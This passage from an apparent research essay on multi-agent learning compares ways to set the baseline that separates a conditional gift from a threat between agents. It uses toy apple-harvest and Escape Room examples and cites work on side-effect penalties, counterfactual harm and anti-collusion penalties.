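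- the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in its last step only.

A starting-state baseline can make an agent interfere with events it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Two of the three penalties that used the starting state led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the person eating the sushi would have changed the environment. A past-payoff baseline has a similar fault. If a bad harvest cuts what the recipient gathers on its own from 4 to 3, its payoff from refusing falls further below its past payoff of 6, although the giver did not cause the bad harvest.

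The second comparison can make an agent undo what it has achieved. An agent earned 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Retraining is the gift baseline closest to this comparison, because it uses a world in which the gifts never began. Leaving the distant patch aside, suppose the giver once rewarded the recipient for planting trees, which raised the recipient's gathering from 4 to 6. The giver now proposes to reward a third agent for cutting them down unless the recipient helps. Retrained agents would never have planted the trees, so the baseline is 4 and the proposal counts as an offer. If the gifts are instead turned off only from now on, the trees are still standing, so the baseline is 6 and the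 proposal counts as a threat.

The last comparison avoids both faults by judging each step once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed damage, Krakovna and colleagues simulate two futures in which the agent stays idle, one starting from the state after the action and the other from the state after doing nothing. The same method could catch the dead trees, but only if someone applies it when the giver first rewards neglect, because the two futures no longer differ by the time the giver makes its later proposal.

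Their paper also describes a case that this method doesn't solve. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty doesn't register coffee that the agent spills while driving. In the apple example, the giver still blocks the distant patch when it stops making gifts, so the blocking doesn't register either. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one without knowing the task. Opening the path would be a sensible default for the giver, but someone would have to choose it.

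### Training the agents again

Retraining changes that default without anyone having to choose a new one. Without a gift channel, the giver can't buy help, so it gets 3 whether or not it blocks the path. If blocking takes any effort, a new giver learns to leave the path open and the recipient gathers 7. Retraining also stops the hired agent from firing its beam and keeps the fruit trees alive. Of the six candidates, it comes closest to showing what would have happened if no one had tried to influence the recipient.

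It also gives the ordinary answer in the Escape Room, that a gift for pulling the lever is an offer. Yang and colleagues found that no agent got a positive reward there when standard learners trained independently without gifts. An agent that declines to pull the lever and gets 0 is therefore no worse off than it would have been without gifts.

The method is less reliable when agents without gifts could settle into several patterns of behaviour. If blocking the path takes no effort, a new giver has no reason to prefer either option, so its choice is random. If half the training runs end with the path open and half with it blocked, the average is 5.5, which no recipient ever gets. The medium-risk Stag Hunt is a real example. Agents without gifts hunted together in 8.6% of runs, so if the others all foraged, the average reward was about 1.09, although each agent got either 2 or 1. A researcher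 would do better to report how often the refusal outcome falls below the retrained result, and by how much.

Testing the same agents for longer doesn't remove this uncertainty. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of trading agents for 40,000 episodes per pair, then tested each pair for 500 episodes. Each pair's results were almost identical across test episodes, and the visible spread came mainly from differences between pairs. In the apple example, with half the runs at 7 and half at 4, the average would have a standard error of about 0.5 with ten runs and 0.15 with a hundred.

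Calculating the outcome directly is difficult. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, note that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which means no known method is efficient for every game. If a game has several equilibria, the researcher would also have to choose among them. If researchers train agents instead, it isn't obvious when to stop. In Lupu and Precup's Harvest, agents without gifts went through a long collapse before they recovered, so a researcher who stopped at episode 2,500 would set a much lower baseline than one who waited for the recovery.

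A world without gifts may also be harsher than one with gifts. If agents that can't trade learn to fire beams at each other until the recipient gets only 2, retraining sets the baseline at 2. A giver could then leave the recipient with as little as 2 for refusing, without this counting as a threat.

### Removing only the condition

Another approach, the same-size baseline, gives the recipient the average gift whatever it does. If the recipient helps with probability p and gets 2 each time, the average gift is 2p and the baseline is 4 + 2p. Refusing yields 4, which is below the baseline whenever p is above zero. But the same is true of a stranger's first offer to reward help, so defining threats by this baseline would classify every conditional gift that ever works as a threat. The baseline is still useful as an experimental control.

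Koulouris and Campajola make a similar comparison with trained agents. In their simulated market, two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset within ten steps. Selling quickly lowers the price for both. The agents learned to sell slowly at first, and their costs were lower than in the competitive equilibrium. The researchers then forced one agent to make a larger first sale and replayed the rest of the episode twice. In one replay, the other agent followed its learned policy and responded by selling faster. In the other, it made the sales it would have made without the forced move.

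The difference between the two replays measures the punishment. The first agent gained from its forced move when there was no response, but in all 10,000 paired tests the response made it lose more than it had gained. On average, the punisher lost almost nothing by punishing.

To find the original profitable move, the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed list of sales. They point out that freezing an agent's parameters would not have been enough, because a frozen policy can still react to what its opponent does. Likewise, testing what happens when a gift continues after a refusal requires fixing the gifts themselves, not just the giver's network.

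In the apple example, a researcher would force the recipient to refuse. The recipient then gets 4 if the giver responds as it has learned to, and 6 if the giver repeats the gifts it makes when the recipient helps. Helping yields 5, so refusing would gain the recipient 1 if the gifts continued. Withholding them takes away 2, which is enough for the threat to work.

The payment for pulling the lever in the Escape Room gives the same two numbers. The agent nets 1 for pulling. It would get 2 for staying put if the gift continued, and gets 0 without the gift. The replay test shows that withholding influences the recipient, but it can't distinguish a revoked gift from a new offer. The test would be more useful for checking whether a giver still withholds at all, which was in doubt in Cleanup.

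The trading experiment also offers some evidence about the punisher's motive. Koulouris and Campajola sampled thousands of selling plans close to the punisher's own and found that such plans could have earned it more while hurting its opponent less. A similar check on a giver would be informative only if giving doesn't reduce its own reward, since otherwise it gains by withholding. The evidence comes from one forced move between two agents in a market with almost no random price changes.

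Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate an action's effects in a more general way. One of their examples has an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient and a clinician who can override it. A different suggestion might help only because it prompts the clinician to step in. To isolate that part, they compare three versions of events. Applied to the apples, with the gift treated as the giver's later action, these would be:

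- the recipient refuses and the giver withholds, which leaves the recipient with 4;
- the recipient helps and the giver pays, which leaves it with 5;
- the recipient helps but the giver acts as if it had refused, which leaves it with 3.

Refusing lowers the recipient's reward by 1 overall. The last two versions show that the giver's response lowers it by 2, while the effort the recipient saves raises it by 1. With recorded data, Triantafyllou and colleagues must assume how chance would have played out in events that never happened. In a simulation, a researcher can reuse the same random numbers. Like the replay test, the method measures what the giver did to the recipient, but not whether the recipient was entitled to better treatment.

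### Formal definitions of harm

Formal definitions of harm make that gap explicit, because they take the baseline as an input. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing what an agent did with a default action:

harm = expected value of max(0, reward under the default action − actual reward)

Withholding the 2 causes no harm if the default is to give nothing, because the recipient gets 4 either way, but it causes a harm of 2 if the default is to keep giving. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. This doesn't harm Bob if Alice is just an acquaintance, but it does if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for the clubs. They give no general method for choosing the default and leave the choice to whoever asks the question.

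Their formula does detect harm that averages hide. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But only the second treatment kills patients who would have recovered untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients. A gift schedule can hide harm in the same way. Suppose a giver gives 4 after half of all refusals and nothing after the rest. The average refusal outcome is 6, the same as under the old gift, yet half of all refusals leave the recipient with 4. With the old gift as the default, the formula gives an expected harm of 1.

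*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and an alternative would have led to something better. Beckers and colleagues argue that definitions based on a default action miss some harms. A doctor who follows standard guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient, but such a definition finds no harm if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should then be no treatment. The objection matters for gifts because a giver that has always withheld them after refusals could present withholding after a refusal as its default action.

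We still need a way to set the default level. Beckers and colleagues give another example, in which a golfer's caddy has received new clubs at the start of every season, and they find it plausible that giving him none this year harms him. They also think that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They offer no general method for choosing the default, and they think a definition should make disagreement about it visible. That seems right for people arguing about a case, but a channel that approves or rejects gifts automatically needs a specific number.

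### Past averages and equal shares

A past average and a critic's estimate are easy to compute, but like any baseline set by expectations, they fall if the giver mistreats the recipient or pauses its gifts. If the average covers the last 100 rounds, the giver would lose about 200 in reward by pausing long enough to clear its gifts from the average, because it would get 3 per round instead of the 5 it could get with help. A longer window increases this loss. Using the recipient's best past average would make the tactic useless, but the baseline would then never fall after a good period.

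A further problem arises if a monitor reads the critic's estimate after the change. The estimate moves towards what the recipient gets on average, so it approaches 5 as the recipient learns to help. Refusing still yields only 4, so the condition looks like a threat no matter how long ago it began. A first offer from a stranger would come to look like a threat in the same way.

An equal split requires no history, but it needs another baseline to determine the total to be divided. The agents earn 7 together if the path is blocked and 10 if it is open, so the equal share is either 3.5 or 5, and the higher share turns the same condition into a threat. The split also assumes that the agents' rewards are comparable. If a designer multiplies the giver's rewards by ten with the path blocked, the giver's 3 becomes 30 and the recipient's equal share rises from 3.5 to 17, though neither agent behaves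 differently.

Even with comparable rewards, an equal split measures inequality, not influence. Suppose a recipient gathers 1 and a giver that has never interfered with it gathers 9. An equal split sets the baseline at 5, so the giver's first offer of work would count as a threat. The idea that the recipient is owed an equal share is a moral claim, not an estimate of what would have happened without gifts.

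### Turning the baselines into rules

A designer could use any of these baselines as a floor, so that a recipient that refuses never ends up with less than its baseline. Since refusing yields 4 before gifts, the giver must make up any shortfall with a gift after refusal. To get help, it must then give at least 1 more for helping than for refusing. The table leaves out the tiny extra amount that would make the recipient strictly prefer to help.

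| Baseline used as a floor | Gift after refusal | Gift for helping | Recipient's total | Giver's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policies, or gifts off from now on (4) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Equal split (3.5) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Past average (6) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Retraining (7) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Same-size unconditional gift | Same as for helping | No amount works | – | – |

The floor based on frozen policies allows every gift schedule if refusing means carrying on as before and the other agents behave the same way with gifts as without. In that case, it adds nothing to the ban on negative payments.

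The same-size floor, by contrast, is too strict. It requires the gift for refusing to be at least as large as the average gift. Let C be the gift for helping, D the gift for refusing and p the chance that the recipient helps. The average gift is pC + (1 − p)D, and D can be at least that large only if it is at least as large as C. The rule therefore bans giving more for helping than for refusing.

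A floor based on past gifts protects the recipient's payoff of 6 and still lets the agents trade, and the giver does better than the payoff of 1 it got from giving unconditionally. But the rule works badly when gifts are capped. If no gift may exceed 2, as in the Escape Room, the giver must give the full 2 even after a refusal and has nothing left to reward help.

A baseline based on past rewards also discourages giving. If one gift of 2 sets a floor that the giver must maintain for good, the giver commits itself to gifts worth 200 at a discount factor of 0.99. A slowly adjusting average reduces this burden but doesn't remove it. Suppose the average starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. A single gift of 2 raises it to 0.2, and the giver must then give 0.2 after every refusal. Those gifts keep the average at 0.2, so the obligation never shrinks. If the recipient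 always refuses, the gifts total 21.8 in discounted reward, including the first. A sensible giver might never make the first gift, and both agents would lose the trade that it could have led to.

The designer must also decide whether the floor applies to a giver that stops. If it does, no gift can end, but if it doesn't, the giver can stop, wait for the average to fall and resume giving with its condition attached. Some exception for givers with nothing left to give seems necessary. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) provides one for tips. If the customary 20% tip is $20 but the customer has only $5 in cash, leaving $1 counts as a shortfall of $4, not $19. By that measure, a giver that had spent its whole gift budget would do no harm by withholding.

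The retraining floor is the only one in the table that removes the giver's reason to block the path. While the path is blocked, the giver must transfer 3 after a refusal or 4 for help, and the help is worth only 4. It ends up with at most 3, which it could have had by opening the path and transferring nothing. But the rule would also require these transfers if a fallen tree had blocked the path, unless the retrained agents faced the same accident. It would also require training many new pairs whenever the environment changed. Retraining is therefore better suited to judging an experiment afterwards than to regulating rewards while the agents interact.

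### Simpler protections and what they cost

A designer could skip the calculation and regulate gifts directly, for instance by allowing only unconditional ones. In the apple example, the help would stop, and the two agents' combined reward would fall from 10 to 7. In the two-player Escape Room, the pair would lose the joint reward of 9 that they can get when one agent rewards the other for pulling the lever. Unconditional gifts can still insure an agent against a risky attempt at cooperation, but an agent could no longer withdraw its gifts when a neighbour strips the apple trees bare.

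A ban on conditions also needs a way to detect them. Removing the recipient's action from the gift function's inputs wouldn't be enough, because the giver can often see the action's result in the environment. Sivachandran and Paleja offer a more direct test, CURB, which they developed for pricing software that learns to keep firms' prices high by punishing price cuts. CURB compares how likely an agent is to take each action after its rival cooperates and after its rival defects. It scores the difference from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap) and subtracts a multiple of that score from the agent's reward. It also feeds the agents artificial experiences in which defection goes unpunished.

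Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, for two players under idealized conditions, a strong enough penalty leaves no stable arrangement that depends on punishment. In their experiments, CURB substantially reduced collusion between simple Q-learners that set prices or quantities, and it also worked with neural networks that set prices. Koulouris and Campajola describe the retaliation in these tests as weaker but still present.

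CURB's measure would need changing for gifts, because it ignores how much the actions differ. An agent that always gives 2 for help and 1.9 for refusal would score 1, the same as one that always gives 2 for help and nothing for refusal. The difference between the average gifts for help and for refusal would be a better measure. CURB also has a different aim, because colluding firms reward each other at their customers' expense and a regulator wants their reciprocity to end. In the Escape Room, reciprocity harms nobody outside the pair.

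Requiring notice before a gift ends would preserve more reciprocity. Suppose the giver must keep paying 2 for N rounds after announcing that it will stop because the recipient no longer helps. The recipient saves 1 per round by not helping during the notice period, then loses the net 1 per round it was getting from the arrangement. With a discount factor of 0.99, a recipient that can't get the gifts back does better to keep helping if the notice period is 68 rounds or shorter, and to stop helping if it is longer. If helping once cancels the notice, even a short notice period fails to keep the recipient helping every round, because it can wait until the last round of the period to help.

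A notice period also reduces the giver's reward when it wants to make an old gift conditional. The giver gets 1 per round during the notice period instead of 5, so it loses 200 over 50 rounds. The recipient's benefit is less certain. A person can use the time to find another source of income. For a LIO recipient, the designer would have to add a countdown to its observations and let it experience enough withdrawals to learn what the countdown means. A learner that can't use the warning only receives the gift for longer.

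A right to refuse gifts, which Yang and colleagues suggested for more intelligent agents, is the least restrictive fix, since recipients that want to trade can still accept. It would help most against gifts that do lasting damage. A recipient given 3 per round to neglect trees worth 2 per round gains 1 per round while the gifts last, but loses 2 per round once they stop, because the trees are dead. At a discount factor of 0.99, accepting is worthwhile only if the gifts last at least 110 rounds. A recipient that could foresee this might refuse. An ordinary learner would accept because doing so raises its reward immediately, so its owner might have to refuse on its behalf.

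The right to refuse gifts doesn't protect an agent whose rival accepts a gift to attack it. It also doesn't help the recipient in the apple example. If that recipient turns down the conditional gift of 2, it gets 4, the same amount the giver would have left it with for refusing to help.
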